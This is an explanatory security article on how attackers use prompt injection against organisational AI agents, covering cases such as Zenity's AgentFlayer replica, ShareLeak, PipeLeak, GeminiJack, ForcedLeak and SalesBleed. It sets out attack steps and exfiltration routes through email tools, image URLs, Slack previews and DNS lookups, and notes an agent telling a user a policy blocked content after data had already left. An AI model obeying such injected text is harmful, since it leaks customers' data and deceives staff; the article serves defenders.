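# How attackers exploit organisational AI agents built on cloud platforms

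## What is an organisational agent, and what can an attacker want from it?

An organisational agent is a language model that an organisation has set up to read its data and act through its systems. These agents answer customers' questions, look up orders, summarise documents and send email. An organisation can rent an agent-building platform, a hosted service on which its people configure or code agents, run them and connect them to other systems. Microsoft, Salesforce, ServiceNow, Amazon and Google sell such platforms. An agent's maker is whoever builds and publishes it on the platform, whether an office employee or a professional developer.

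More than 80% of Fortune 500 companies use active AI agents, according to Microsoft data cited by Fortune and repeated in People Matters, a human-resources publication. Microsoft sells agents, so it has an interest in the figure. The figure also counts a company with one active agent the same as a company with thousands, and it doesn't measure how many of these agents read text from strangers or have access worth stealing.

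### The parts of an agent

This section and later ones use an invented example. An insurer runs a support agent that starts whenever an email arrives at its public address. The agent can query customer records and send mail. A customer emails to ask why the insurer has not paid her claim.

The arriving email sets off a trigger, which starts the agent without a person asking it to. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's platform, the trigger puts information about the event into a message called the payload and sends it to the agent through a connector, as Microsoft's *Event trigger overview* explains. A connector is a ready-made link, with stored credentials, between an agent and another system, here the mailbox. The payload can also include the maker's instructions for handling that kind of event, so the agent may receive a stranger's words and the maker's instructions in the same message.

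Software around the model, usually called the orchestrator, now assembles a prompt. The prompt contains the owner's instructions, which set out the agent's job and its limits, then the payload, then any useful passages from the agent's knowledge sources, such as the insurer's claims handbook. The model processes all of this as one text and outputs a next step. Here it calls a tool, which is an operation available to the agent, to look up the customer's claim. The platform runs the query and adds the result to the text. When the model processes the text again, it includes the claim record, with a note that a repair invoice is missing, and the model calls another tool to send the customer a reply. The model only produces text that names a tool and fills in its inputs, and ordinary software runs the tool, so the model never accesses the database or mail server directly.

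Each call needs permission from the system it reaches. That permission depends on the agent identity, which is the account or role whose permissions apply when the agent acts. The identity may be an account that exists only for the agent, the account of the person asking, or the maker's account. According to Microsoft's *Add an event trigger*, event triggers can use only the maker's account.

The remaining two parts are memory and the runtime. Memory holds what the agent keeps from earlier exchanges, either within one conversation or across many, and some platforms let several agents share it. The runtime is the computing environment where the agent's code runs. According to *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime*, published by Amazon's cloud division AWS, each session on its Amazon Bedrock AgentCore platform gets its own small virtual machine, which AWS shuts down and wipes afterwards.

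Working agents are more complicated than this. Microsoft's *Copilot Studio overview* defines an agent as something that coordinates language models, and Pluto Security, a security firm that built test agents on the platform, found that one user message could pass through three of them. At the time of its tests, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the planning by default, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini handled an inline prompt tool, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 operated a web browser. Pluto Security also lists sources other than the user's message from which text reached the orchestrator: web addresses that the maker had told the agent to fetch, knowledge sources, the instructions of connected sub-agents, and the descriptions that tool suppliers write for their own tools.

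### Two kinds of platform

On business platforms, employees configure agents through menus and plain-language descriptions. Microsoft advertises Copilot Studio as accessible to people without an extensive technical background. In Salesforce's equivalent, Agentforce, administrators define an agent's topics, which limit the jobs it handles, and its actions, which are its tools. Salesforce's *Best Practices for Building Secure Agentforce Service Agents* gives the example of an agent with the topic of order management, which would answer questions about returns but decline ones about installation. ServiceNow's customers can configure agents inside the system that already holds their support tickets and workflows.

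On developer platforms, customers build agents by writing code. AgentCore runs agents that developers have written with any framework and any model, and offers the surrounding parts as separate services. AWS's *Overview* of the platform lists, among others, a runtime, a memory service, a gateway that turns a company's existing programming interfaces into tools, an identity service, and a policy service that checks each tool call at the gateway before it runs. Google's Vertex AI Agent Engine is also a developer platform. Microsoft makes the same distinction between two of its own products, Copilot Studio and the code-first Azure AI Foundry. The distinction is a bit blurred in practice, since AgentCore also has a "harness", a ready-made agent loop for which the developer supplies little more than a model, instructions and tools.

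On a business platform, most of the weak points an attacker can exploit are settings that control which records an agent can search, whose credentials it uses and who can talk to it. A developer platform has these weak points too, along with program code, software packages, network rules and a role in the customer's cloud account, where the company may keep much else besides the agent.

Microsoft's general guidance, *Describe the shared responsibility model*, splits an AI system into three layers. The platform layer holds the model, its infrastructure and the built-in filters. The application layer covers configuration, data sources and connectors, and the usage layer covers what people do with the result. The more the provider manages, the less the customer has to secure, which is why Microsoft advises organisations to start with its finished products. A custom agent leaves the customer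 with more to secure. Microsoft markets Copilot Studio to people who have never designed software, but its notice to Copilot Studio customers makes them "solely responsible for the design, development, and implementation" of their agents.

Salesforce divides the work in a similar way. It secures the underlying platform with encryption, access controls and threat detection, and supplies topic limits and a toxicity filter. The customer's administrators decide what data an agent can reach, which actions it can take, and which of those require the user to log in first.

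AWS states more bluntly that customers must prevent prompt injection. Its *Security and access controls* also makes them responsible for the agent's code and permissions, while AWS handles hardware isolation between sessions, operating system patches and service availability. The harness checks that a request has the right structure but does not inspect what the prompt means. Customers can add content screening at the gateway, but a caller who can reach the runtime directly bypasses it. AgentCore's Instances option runs agents on machines in the customer's own account, which changes the division of responsibility, according to AWS's *Security model and permissions for Runtime Instances*.

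So all three providers leave the customer with the choices that decide how much damage a misled agent can do.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its owner's. In direct injection, the attacker talks to the agent, for instance through a chat window on a company's website. In indirect injection, the text is in material the agent reads, and the attacker may have no access to the agent. For example, a job candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling a recruiter's model to approve the application, and the model, which was meant to score the CV, follows that instruction.

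That case comes from *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025. It was written by David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research. In SQL injection, an older attack, text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can prevent this by writing queries that keep commands separate from values, because a database engine processes the two differently. A language model doesn't make that distinction. It predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from all the text before it, whoever wrote it. David C concludes that developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection completely in the same way.

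People often confuse injection with jailbreaking, which means talking a model into output that its developer forbids. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term prompt injection, insists on the distinction in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). He observes that agent makers who confuse the two tend to dismiss injection as an embarrassment for the model vendor. With an organisational agent, the organisation bears the loss, because the agent holds the organisation's permissions.

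Security engineers have long called this situation a confused deputy problem. A confused deputy is a program with legitimate permissions that is tricked into using them for someone who lacks them. The insurer's agent is allowed to read customer records, but a stranger who emails it is not. If the stranger's email steers the agent into looking up those records, the stranger has in effect read them.

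Ordinary access control does not detect this attack, even though it is working correctly. It checks which identity is making a request and whether that identity may perform the operation. The agent's account has permission to query the records system and to send messages through the mail server, so both requests pass. Nobody has stolen a password or broken into a server, and the log shows the agent's usual activity. Access control cannot check whose wishes the agent is carrying out, because the request does not include that information. Microsoft describes the same pattern in Copilot Studio, where manipulated instructions lead to unauthorised use of tools "without directly compromising the underlying systems".

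Some confused-deputy problems can be fixed. AWS, for example, tells customers to use the policy attached to an agent's role to specify the account and agents for which AgentCore may assume that role. This stops AgentCore from using the role for somebody else's agent, but it doesn't stop the right agent, properly authenticated, from acting on text from someone it should not obey. That is why David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and argues for limiting what they can do once confused.

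### What an attacker can get

David C also measures what is at stake by the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. By that measure, an attacker could take the insurer's customer records and send mail from its address. With an agent that can change bank details, the attacker could take the payments that follow. On a developer platform, the permissions of the role under which the agent runs may be more valuable, since they can extend to parts of the cloud account that have nothing to do with the agent.

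Data theft is the most studied of these harms. Willison argues that an attacker can easily trick an agent into handing over private data if the agent reads untrusted text, has access to the data, and has some way to send it out. Even then, the attack may fail, because models do not respond the same way every time. It is more certain that the theft requires all three conditions. Without untrusted text, the attacker cannot inject instructions; without private data, there is nothing to take; and without a way to send data out, the attacker never receives it.

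The insurer's support agent meets all three:

- Untrusted text: anyone in the world can send it an email, and every email starts it.
- Sensitive data: it can query customer records. If that tool covers all customers and not only the one who wrote, so does the exposure.
- A way out: it can send mail.

This design is ordinary, and the agent would be useless without each of its features. The mailbox supplies both the first condition and the third. Limiting the agent to replies would not help much, because it would be replying to the attacker. The attacker's email starts the agent, so no employee has to click on anything or even make an ordinary request.

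The three conditions in Willison's test cover only data theft, so an agent that passes the test may still be dangerous. Suppose the insurer removed every way of sending data out but let the agent update bank details. An injected email could then redirect a claim payment without any records leaving the company.

### Where attackers start

The attackers with the least access are anonymous outsiders who have no account, password or inside contact. They need only a place where the organisation accepts text, such as an inbox, a web form, a public chat window, or a web page that an agent will later fetch. In September 2026 the security firm Zenity published a proof of concept against Agentforce that began with a public form for sales enquiries. The form's contents went into the customer database. When an agent later processed the record in the normal course of business, it treated hidden text in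 it as instructions and leaked data such as company names and deal sizes, Infosecurity Magazine reports. Nobody had to click on anything the attacker sent. All three conditions were present, and two boundaries failed, because the agent did not separate the record's contents from instructions and a filter on outgoing links let the data through. Salesforce fixed the filter on August 18, before Zenity published. Zenity sells protection for agents, so it has a reason to stress that the pattern is general, but the fix suggests that Salesforce took the finding seriously.

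An ordinary employee starts with more access than an outsider. Employees can talk to internal agents, share documents that colleagues' agents will read, and on many business platforms build agents themselves. If an agent's identity can see more than the employee can, the employee may only need to ask for the data, without using prompt injection. Michael Bargury, Zenity's co-founder, told Fortune that his firm had seen many cases of agents revealing material information to employees who should not have had it. According to People Matters, Microsoft says its Copilot assistant shows users only data they already have permission to view. Both can be true, because companies leave old sharing links and overly broad group permissions in place for years, and an agent searches the data they expose far faster than a person would.

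A third starting point is a limited account in the organisation's cloud, perhaps a contractor's or one the attacker has stolen. The account may be allowed to do little more than call an agent. AWS warns customers not to give an agent's role more privileges than the people who can invoke it have. If a customer ignores that advice, the attacker can use the agent to do things the account itself isn't allowed to do.

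The last possible attacker is the supplier of a tool. Organisations add tools that other companies write and host, often through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to models. The supplier controls the tool's description and its results, and the model processes both. Suppliers of "skills", which are bundles of instructions and scripts, have similar control. AgentCore's harness loads skills into an agent's context and treats them as trusted without inspecting them. AWS makes the customer responsible for reviewing skills before use and for controlling who can substitute others. It also sells a registry in which an organisation can review and approve tools and skills before its developers use them. A dishonest supplier would have to get past that review or change the tool afterwards.

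## How does text from outside take control of an agent?

A language model predicts each token from all the text before it, so the insurer's agent can treat its owner's words differently from a customer's only if something in the text distinguishes them.

An agent can follow plain-language instructions because its training data contains many requests followed by text that carries them out. For the same reason, a request buried in an email makes the matching tool call more likely, even though nobody at the insurer made the request.

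### What delimiters and training change

Delimiters are marks that show where one kind of text ends and another begins. Chat models have built-in marks that separate the owner's instructions, the user's message and the results of tools. An agent's maker can add more, for example by putting each email between two tags and telling the model to treat everything between them only as information. This helps by giving the model a clue about who wrote the text. But a sender can write a fake mark into the email, followed by a fake message from the owner. Careful software prevents this forgery by stripping or recoding such marks before they reach the model. A larger problem remains, because the words between the tags still influence every token that the model outputs afterwards.

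Developers can train a model to resist injections by giving it examples in which an email or web page contradicts the owner's instructions, and rewarding outputs that stick to the instructions. A model trained this way ignores many injections that it would otherwise have followed, but the training doesn't guarantee that it will ignore them all. An attacker can look for wording unlike anything in the training examples, and can keep sending new attempts if the agent reads a public mailbox.

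The agent's job makes it harder to decide which requests to follow, because the insurer wants it to act on the request in the customer's email. A model that ignored every request in incoming mail would be safe but useless. The model therefore has to separate the requests the insurer would approve of from those it wouldn't, and a request for somebody else's claim may differ from a legitimate one only by a claim number. Ordinary software could catch that particular case by checking that the sender is the claimant before it returned a record, but the check would have to run outside the model.

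Security firms that attack agents in tests describe the cause similarly. Noma Security, which found a flaw in Agentforce called ForcedLeak, said the model could not tell legitimate data from malicious instructions, according to Security Affairs' *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection*. Researchers at Aim Security, who found a comparable flaw called EchoLeak in the Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant, told Fortune (2025) that it came from a fundamental design flaw in agents. They compared it with the software vulnerabilities of the 1990s that let attackers take control of devices. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reached the same diagnosis, and unlike security firms, it has no product to sell and so does not benefit when customers think a problem is fundamental.

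### Where the text gets in

On most platforms, an attacker can put the text in several places. Adversa AI's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Agent Security Risks*, an assessment by a security vendor, lists web chat, Teams channels, email, SharePoint forms and a programming interface as ways into a Copilot Studio agent, and notes that the platform lets makers build agents that don't require a login. Adversa AI's *Salesforce Agentforce Agent Security Risks* lists public sales-enquiry forms, customers' emails and the output of outside tools as ways into agents on Salesforce's platform.

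A mailbox is the most exposed of these inputs if the maker has set the agent to start whenever a message arrives. The attacker needs only the address, which the company publishes if it is a support mailbox.

A public web form is just as easy for an attacker to use, but its text reaches the agent less directly. The form's software saves the entry to a list or database. The new entry may trigger an agent immediately, or an agent may read it only when an employee asks about it. By then the text looks like any other company record, and the record may not show that an outsider wrote it. Support tickets work the same way. Anyone allowed to file a ticket, whether a customer or a junior employee, can write text that an agent later summarises, and researchers have planted instructions in ServiceNow tickets.

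An agent finds shared documents through search, so an attacker can reach it without interacting with it directly. The attacker only has to add a document to the collection the agent searches and write it so that it is likely to match some employee's question.

Ordinary input checks do little at any of these entry points because injected instructions are written in prose. A form can reject a phone number that contains letters, but a comment field has to accept prose.

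### Zenity's test on a customer-service agent

In October 2024 Microsoft released a video about an agent that the consulting firm McKinsey had built in Copilot Studio. The agent watched a customer-service inbox. For each request, it looked up the customer's earlier engagements, chose a suitable consultant and emailed that person the background, all without human involvement. Zenity's researchers built and attacked a simplified replica, not McKinsey's own agent.

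Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer*, the first of two articles with that main title, describes the replica, which started whenever an email reached its inbox. It had a knowledge file showing which support representative looked after which account, one tool that fetched Salesforce records and another that sent email, and detailed instructions about its job. CX Today's *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* adds that the Salesforce system was a sandbox, or test copy. Before they started, the researchers confirmed that the agent routed requests properly.

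They then played an outsider who had discovered the inbox address and knew nothing else about the agent. The attack took four steps, each with an email that carried injected instructions:

1. The first email told the agent to send the names of its knowledge sources to the attacker's address. The agent replied with them.
2. The second, which was nearly identical, asked for its tools. The reply listed the Salesforce and email tools and also an internal search tool that Copilot Studio uses behind the scenes, which the researchers had not added themselves.
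3. The third used the file name from step 1 and asked for the file's contents. Seconds later the attacker had the whole file.
4. The fourth used the tool name from step 2. The agent fetched customer records from Salesforce and mailed them out.

The last two steps come from the second article, Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* on data exfiltration. The amounts of data taken were small. The stolen file had about ten rows, though Zenity says a single reply can hold about 100. The fourth email produced dozens of customer records, as many as would fit in one message. In its captions, Zenity calls this the "entire CRM" (customer relationship management database), which overstates what the demonstration showed. An attacker who wanted the rest would presumably have sent more emails, and nothing in Zenity's account suggests that the agent would have stopped answering.

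This was a zero-click attack in the full sense, because no employee clicked on anything or had to ask the agent for anything.

Several boundaries failed together. The trigger accepted mail from anyone, and the model followed the email instead of its own detailed instructions. The Salesforce tool returned records of customers unconnected to the sender. The email tool accepted an outside address, although this agent's job was to write to colleagues. Limiting recipients to colleagues would have barely affected the replica's work and would have blocked the route Zenity used to send data out. The invented insurer couldn't set this limit because its agent has to answer customers.

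Zenity advises specifying which addresses may start an agent. This works for an agent that serves a known group, but a customer-service inbox is meant to receive email from people the company may not know yet. Even a list of existing customers would let in email from a dishonest customer or an intruder using a customer's mailbox.

Zenity reported the attack to Microsoft on February 21, 2025. Microsoft opened a case a week later, confirmed the behaviour on March 13 and issued a fix on April 24. The next day, Zenity verified that its attack emails no longer worked. On April 28, Microsoft paid a bounty of $8,000, rated the flaw critical and listed its impact as information disclosure.

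Microsoft didn't tell Zenity what it had changed. Zenity inferred from its own testing that the fix was mainly a classifier, a separate model that screens incoming text and blocks whatever looks like an injection. If so, the fix blocked these emails but left the agent's trigger, tools and permissions unchanged. Zenity says that other wordings would get past the classifier, but its article doesn't include an example. The claim is plausible because classifiers have known limits.

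Zenity sells protection for Copilot Studio agents, and its statements about who was at fault vary somewhat with the audience. In the research article, it says agents aren't safe "even if you build them just right". On a product page about Copilot Studio, it describes the agent in its customer-service demonstration as misconfigured. Both descriptions are partly right, because the maker left the inbox open to everyone and the platform let a stranger's email override the maker's instructions. According to CX Today, Zenity also warned at the time that more than 3,500 public-facing agents were open to similar attacks. That figure is a vendor's count of agents that might be vulnerable, not of agents that anyone has broken into.

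*Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection*, a post on the Office 365 IT Pros blog for Microsoft administrators, is openly suspicious of research that security companies publish to enhance their own credentials, but treats this case as serious because Microsoft did. The post also expresses doubt that a company could find such a theft afterwards, since an investigator would have to find one outgoing message with customer records among all the agent's routine activity.

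### ShareLeak: a form that starts an agent

Seven months after Microsoft closed Zenity's case, Capsule Security got similar results in Copilot Studio through a different entry point. It found the flaw on November 24, 2025, and named it ShareLeak. The most detailed account is VentureBeat's *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway* (2026).

Capsule tested an agent that started when someone submitted a form in SharePoint, Microsoft's service for shared files and lists. The form had a comment field open to the public, and Capsule filled it with text that imitated a system message, the kind that carries the owner's instructions. Copilot Studio joined the comment directly to the agent's real instructions without cleaning it first. The agent then queried the SharePoint lists it could access and emailed customer data to an outside address through Outlook.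 According to CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026), the data that such an agent could leak included names, addresses and phone numbers.

The attacker needed access to the form but no account. Nobody at the company had to click on anything or make a request. Data loss prevention rules, which are meant to stop sensitive data from leaving a company, did not trigger because the agent sent the message through an Outlook action it was allowed to use.

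Microsoft confirmed the flaw on December 5, 2025, and patched it on January 15, 2026. It also registered the flaw as CVE-2026-21520, a numbered entry in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities. The entry, published on January 22 as MITRE's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), gives a severity score of 7.5 out of 10 and lists the product as a hosted service, so customers had nothing to install. In its advisory, reproduced in STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21520* (2026), Microsoft rated the flaw critical on its own severity scale, credited Capsule, and reported no known exploitation. The American cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded no exploitation when it assessed the entry two days after publication.

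Microsoft classified the flaw as command injection, which covers software that fails to neutralise special characters in a command. This category fits the imitation system message well, since software can strip the forged marks from a comment, but it fits the rest of the attack less well because instructions in plain prose have no special characters to remove.

Secondary accounts disagree about whether the patch worked. VentureBeat's article says that Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged the request as suspicious "during Capsule's testing", but the data left anyway. CSO Online gives the same account, and Adversa AI describes a prompt shield that flagged the anomaly without blocking the action that followed. None of the three mentions a test after January 15, although VentureBeat's headline gives the impression that data kept leaving after Microsoft had patched the flaw. Claw Times, an online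 outlet, reported that the patch "did not fully prevent data exfiltration", citing VentureBeat and offering no evidence of its own.

So the data left despite a safety warning, but there is no evidence that this happened with the patch in place. These accounts also include no published retest showing that the patch would withstand a reworded comment. The ignored warning matters whether or not the patch works, because Microsoft's software had detected the attack and the platform still sent the email.

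VentureBeat advises companies with form-triggered agents to search their logs for signs of theft between November 24 and January 15. The start date is the day Capsule found the flaw, but an attacker could have found it earlier.

### PipeLeak: a form that waits for an employee

Capsule found a similar weakness in Salesforce's Agentforce and called it PipeLeak. The attacker fills in a public form for sales enquiries, again without an account, and Salesforce stores the entry as a lead, a record of a possible customer. When an employee later asks the agent to review or process that lead, the agent treats the text in the record as part of its task, fetches other leads and emails them out.

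A single form entry was enough to take many records. Capsule's chief executive, Naor Paz, told VentureBeat that his team never reached a limit on how much the agent would send. The main difference between this case and ShareLeak is that a person was present, but in Capsule's test the employee who made the request received no sign that data had left the company and so had nothing to act on.

The agent treated text in a record as an instruction, as in the other cases, and the control on outgoing email also failed. After ForcedLeak, Salesforce had partly closed this route by restricting the web addresses to which an agent could send data, but PipeLeak avoided that restriction by using the agent's authorised email tool.

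Salesforce accepted that the prompt injection was real but called the route by which data could leave "configuration-specific". It pointed out that customers could require human approval for such actions. Paz replied that an agent whose every operation needs approval is "not really an agent". His company sells an alternative to human approval, software that inspects each tool call automatically. It announced its launch and $7 million in funding on the day it published these findings.

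Salesforce was right that an available setting would have interrupted the theft. But Paz objected to a broader requirement than is necessary. A company can require approval for outgoing mail and still let the agent read and summarise records by itself. Capsule's complaint about defaults was a better argument. An employee who builds an agent from menus may never learn that the setting exists, and an agent built without any extra steps works but is insecure.

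Claw Times, citing VentureBeat, reports that a Salesforce spokesperson said the company had "remediated the specific scenario described" and now turns on human confirmation by default when agents send email. The change suggests that the fault did not lie only in customers' configurations. The new default may not cover every agent, however. According to Adversa AI, customers have to turn on confirmation separately for each custom action.

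Microsoft assigned a CVE to ShareLeak, but when Capsule published its findings in April 2026, Salesforce had issued neither a CVE nor a public advisory for PipeLeak. A Salesforce customer who relied on the CVE catalogue would therefore not have heard of PipeLeak. Capsule called Microsoft's decision "highly unusual" for an agent-building platform. EchoLeak had received a CVE in 2025, but that flaw was in a ready-made assistant.

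### GeminiJack: a document that waits in a search index

Noma Security found the shared-document version in June 2025 and reported it to Google the same day, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*. The flaw, which Noma called GeminiJack, affected Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI platform for businesses, and Vertex AI Search, a Google Cloud service for building search tools.

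A company can let Gemini Enterprise search its Gmail, calendars and documents. When an employee asks a question, the software retrieves material that seems relevant and adds it to the model's prompt along with the question, a process called retrieval-augmented generation. A document planted with an attacker's instructions enters the prompt whenever the search ranks it high enough, alongside any confidential material the same search finds. Paganini (2025) reported in *GeminiJack zero-click flaw in Gemini Enterprise allowed corporate data exfiltration* that a calendar invitation or an email could also carry the instructions.

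In Noma's proof of concept, the planted text made the model put the results of a search chosen by the attacker into an image's web address. When the employee's browser tried to load the image, it sent those results to the attacker. SC Media describes these steps and says Noma's video shows the data leaving after a search.

Press accounts called GeminiJack zero-click, and SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data* went further, saying it required no user interaction. SC Media's account suggests that "zero-click" meant only that nobody had to open the attacker's document or click on a link. The document sat in the collection and did nothing until an employee ran an ordinary search.

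The attacker only had to send or share something that ended up in the company's searchable material. The system again failed to separate retrieved text from instructions, this time in a product designed to mix text from many authors. Noma has a product to sell, as TechFinitive's *GeminiJack zero-click vulnerability exposes dangerous underbelly of the AI revolution* points out, but Google has patched the flaw, which makes Noma's finding somewhat more credible.

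### Which agents run unattended, and which wait

All four cases are proofs of concept. Two needed no employee, and two needed an employee to do something routine:

| Case | Where the text entered | What started the agent | What left | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zenity's replica, Copilot Studio | Email to an open inbox | Arrival of the email | A file of about ten rows, then dozens of Salesforce records | Microsoft's fix of April 24, 2025, probably a classifier |
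| ShareLeak, Copilot Studio | Comment field of a SharePoint form | Submission of the form | Customer data from SharePoint lists | Microsoft's patch of January 15, 2026 |
| PipeLeak, Agentforce | Public sales-enquiry form | An employee's request to review the lead | Lead records, with no limit found | Salesforce reports a fix and confirmation by default for email |
| GeminiJack, Gemini Enterprise | Shared document, invitation or email | An employee's search | Results of a search the attacker chose | Google's patch, reported in December 2025 |

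An attacker can choose when to target an unattended agent and, if it replies, learn from its answers. Zenity's replica answered within seconds, and its first two answers supplied the file name and tool name used in the next two emails. An attacker could have tried different wordings, one email at a time, until one worked.

An attacker who plants text for an employee to come across has less control. The text has to work whenever the employee gets to it, with whatever tools the agent then has, and if it fails, the attacker may get no reply to learn from. However, the attacker can submit many forms, and an employee is likely to make the necessary request eventually, because reviewing sales leads and searching company documents are routine work. The need for an employee makes these attacks slower and less certain, but they don't require anyone to make a mistake.

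The employee's presence does make it easier to require approval. When an agent is about to email customer records to an unknown address in the middle of a conversation, the platform can ask the employee first, as Salesforce's new default does. An agent that handles an inbox at night has nobody to ask, so its owner has to let approvals pile up until morning or decide beforehand which messages the agent may send and to whom.

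## How does the data get out?

When an attacker's text has led an agent to look up customer records, those records are still on the platform's servers, in the model's prompt, and the attacker needs a way to get them out. In Zenity's test on the customer-service replica, the agent emailed them out with a tool its maker had given it. Removing that tool blocks one route, but others usually remain because the software around an agent routinely contacts outside servers for reasons unrelated to email.

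### How a request carries data

Suppose the insurer's agent has no email tool and only answers questions from claims staff in a chat window. Data can still get out through a web address. The start of an address names a server, and the rest specifies which page or picture to return but can contain any text. An attacker's server can record the full address of every request, even for pictures that don't exist. So if injected text gets the model to write the address of a picture on that server, with a customer's name and claim number in it, any request for the picture sends those details to the attacker.

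As in GeminiJack, the employee's browser makes the request when it loads the picture. This works because many chat windows accept Markdown, a simple text-formatting notation that can include pictures. The employee may see only a broken-image symbol. Zenity traces the technique to 2023. An ordinary link can send the same data, but only if the employee clicks it.

Data can also leave through link previews in chat programs such as Slack. When someone posts a link, the program fetches the linked page to show a title and thumbnail under the message. If the link points to an attacker's server, that fetch sends the server the address and any data it contains, even if no one reads the message. If the chat company's own servers fetch the page, restricting which servers the employee's browser may contact doesn't prevent the leak.

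A domain-name lookup can carry data even when no connection follows. To contact a named server, a program needs its numerical address, so it sends the name to a resolver, a server that usually belongs to the local network or the cloud provider. If the resolver doesn't have the address, it queries the name server responsible for that domain. The domain's owner chooses that name server, which receives queries about every name under the domain, including names that nobody ever set up. An attacker who owns a domain can therefore make a hijacked agent look up an invented name under it, with a customer's name as the first part, and the query will carry the customer's name to the attacker's name server.

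The data leaves in the DNS lookup itself, so it gets out even if a firewall blocks the connection that would normally come next or the name server answers that no such name exists. A single name has room for only about 250 characters, so a long file needs many lookups, but a program can make thousands. The answers can also carry information back, which gives the attacker a slow two-way link to a machine that supposedly has no connection to the internet.

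### ForcedLeak: a trusted domain that had expired

A company can try to stop data from leaking through image requests by listing the servers from which a browser may load anything. Salesforce had such a list for Agentforce, but ForcedLeak, an attack that Noma Security made public on September 25, 2025, could still send data out through a server the list allowed.

Like PipeLeak, the attack began with a public sales enquiry form, this one made with Salesforce's standard Web-to-Lead feature. The planted instructions stayed in the lead until an employee made an ordinary request for Agentforce to deal with it. The agent then looked up sensitive information in the customer database and put it in an image's web address.

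The browser should have blocked the request to an unknown server. But one of the domains on Salesforce's list of allowed domains had expired, and Noma registered it for about $5 (The Hacker News, 2025). Because the domain was still on the list, the browser allowed the request and sent the data to Noma. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* gives the flaw a severity score of 9.4 out of 10.

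Two boundaries failed. The agent treated a stranger's enquiry as instructions, and the list still marked a domain as trusted after its owner had given it up. The second failure is an old kind of administrative mistake that has little to do with language models. It became serious because attackers could now make the agent write addresses containing customer data.

Noma reported the flaw on July 28, according to Nudge Security's *ForcedLeak indirect prompt injection in Salesforce Agentforce* (2025). Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* reports that by September 8, Salesforce had secured the expired domain again and begun enforcing its Trusted URLs control for Agentforce and its Einstein AI products. Noma had recently raised $100 million for its agent-security platform, as SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* mentions, so it gained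 from the publicity.

Trusted URLs is Salesforce's allowlist for web addresses in an agent's output. The software removes any address that the list does not cover. Customers whose agents need outside pages, such as a feedback form or another company's knowledge base, have to add those addresses to the list or write them into the agent's instructions (Dataconomy, 2025). Each addition makes the agent more useful but slightly weakens the control. Services where anyone can open an account are riskier to add than a company's own server, because an attacker may be able to open an account too.

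Salesforce called Trusted URLs a "crucial defense-in-depth control" for keeping data in after an injection has succeeded, and didn't claim that it would stop injection. This is a sensible way to use an allowlist, but the data is only as safe as the list and the software that enforces it. PipeLeak avoided both by sending the data out by email. The next attack on Agentforce went through the filter.

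### SalesBleed: the filter and the browser disagree

SalesBleed is the Agentforce attack described earlier as the example of how an anonymous outsider can get in. Zenity, which named the attack, disclosed it on September 24, 2026, almost exactly a year after ForcedLeak. Both attacks used the same kind of planted lead, but they differed in how the image URL got past the filter.

To enforce Trusted URLs, Salesforce's redactor had to recognise the web addresses in the agent's answer. The employee's browser also had to recognise them to load the pictures, but it used different rules. The redactor mishandled some domain endings and certain sequences of characters, according to *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM* (Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian security news site. The redactor could therefore miss an address and leave it in the answer without checking it against the allowlist, and the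 browser would still recognise and fetch it.

Flaws like this are common where one program checks a text and another interprets it. Salesforce could update the redactor to catch the cases Zenity found, but browsers accept many malformed addresses, and someone may find another that gets through. A more robust filter would discard every image and link the model wrote and write a new, correctly formatted address for each destination on the list, so that the browser never had to interpret the model's version.

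SalesBleed was zero-click only in the same limited sense as GeminiJack. Infosecurity Magazine says the attack needed no interaction from the victim, but according to Antipov the planted text did nothing until an employee asked Agentforce to process the lead.

When the employee made that request, the agent could look up other records that the employee had permission to see. *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性* (三村, 2026) reports that in Zenity's test environment, the part of Agentforce that handles general customer records could read accounts as well as leads. The researchers took company names, deal sizes and email addresses. Zenity says an attacker could have used the injected text to request anything the agent's query tool could reach, which typically includes contacts. That seems right, since the method used to send the data out worked for any text, whichever fields the agent had looked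 up.

Infosecurity Magazine says that the data left through domain-name lookups, while Antipov describes a request from the browser to the attacker's server. The two accounts are compatible because loading a picture from a named server normally involves a lookup followed by a request, and either can carry data.

Agentforce could also tell the employee that a security policy had blocked the content even though the request had already gone out. This made the failure harder to discover, because an employee who read the notice would reasonably conclude that the protection had worked and would have less reason to report the lead than if they had seen a broken image.

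The planted lead stayed in the database, so its instructions could run on every later request about it. Repairing the filter doesn't delete such leads. After ForcedLeak, The Hacker News relayed advice to search existing leads for unusual instructions, and the same search makes sense after SalesBleed. A lead that the current filter blocks may still succeed if someone finds another way around the filter.

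### What SalesBleed could do in Slack

Many companies connect Agentforce to Slack, the chat program that Salesforce owns. Zenity used Slack's link previews to get data out. The agent put stolen data into a link, and as soon as the link appeared in a message, Slack contacted the attacker's server to build the preview, again without anyone having to click.

Zenity also found that a planted lead could make the agent write to employees. Agentforce's standard action for replying in Slack conversations could post without asking the employee for confirmation or clearly showing who had caused the message. An outsider with no Slack account could therefore get the agent to post a phishing message inside the company under the agent's name. A reply from the company's own agent in a work conversation doesn't look like the outside email that companies train staff to distrust.

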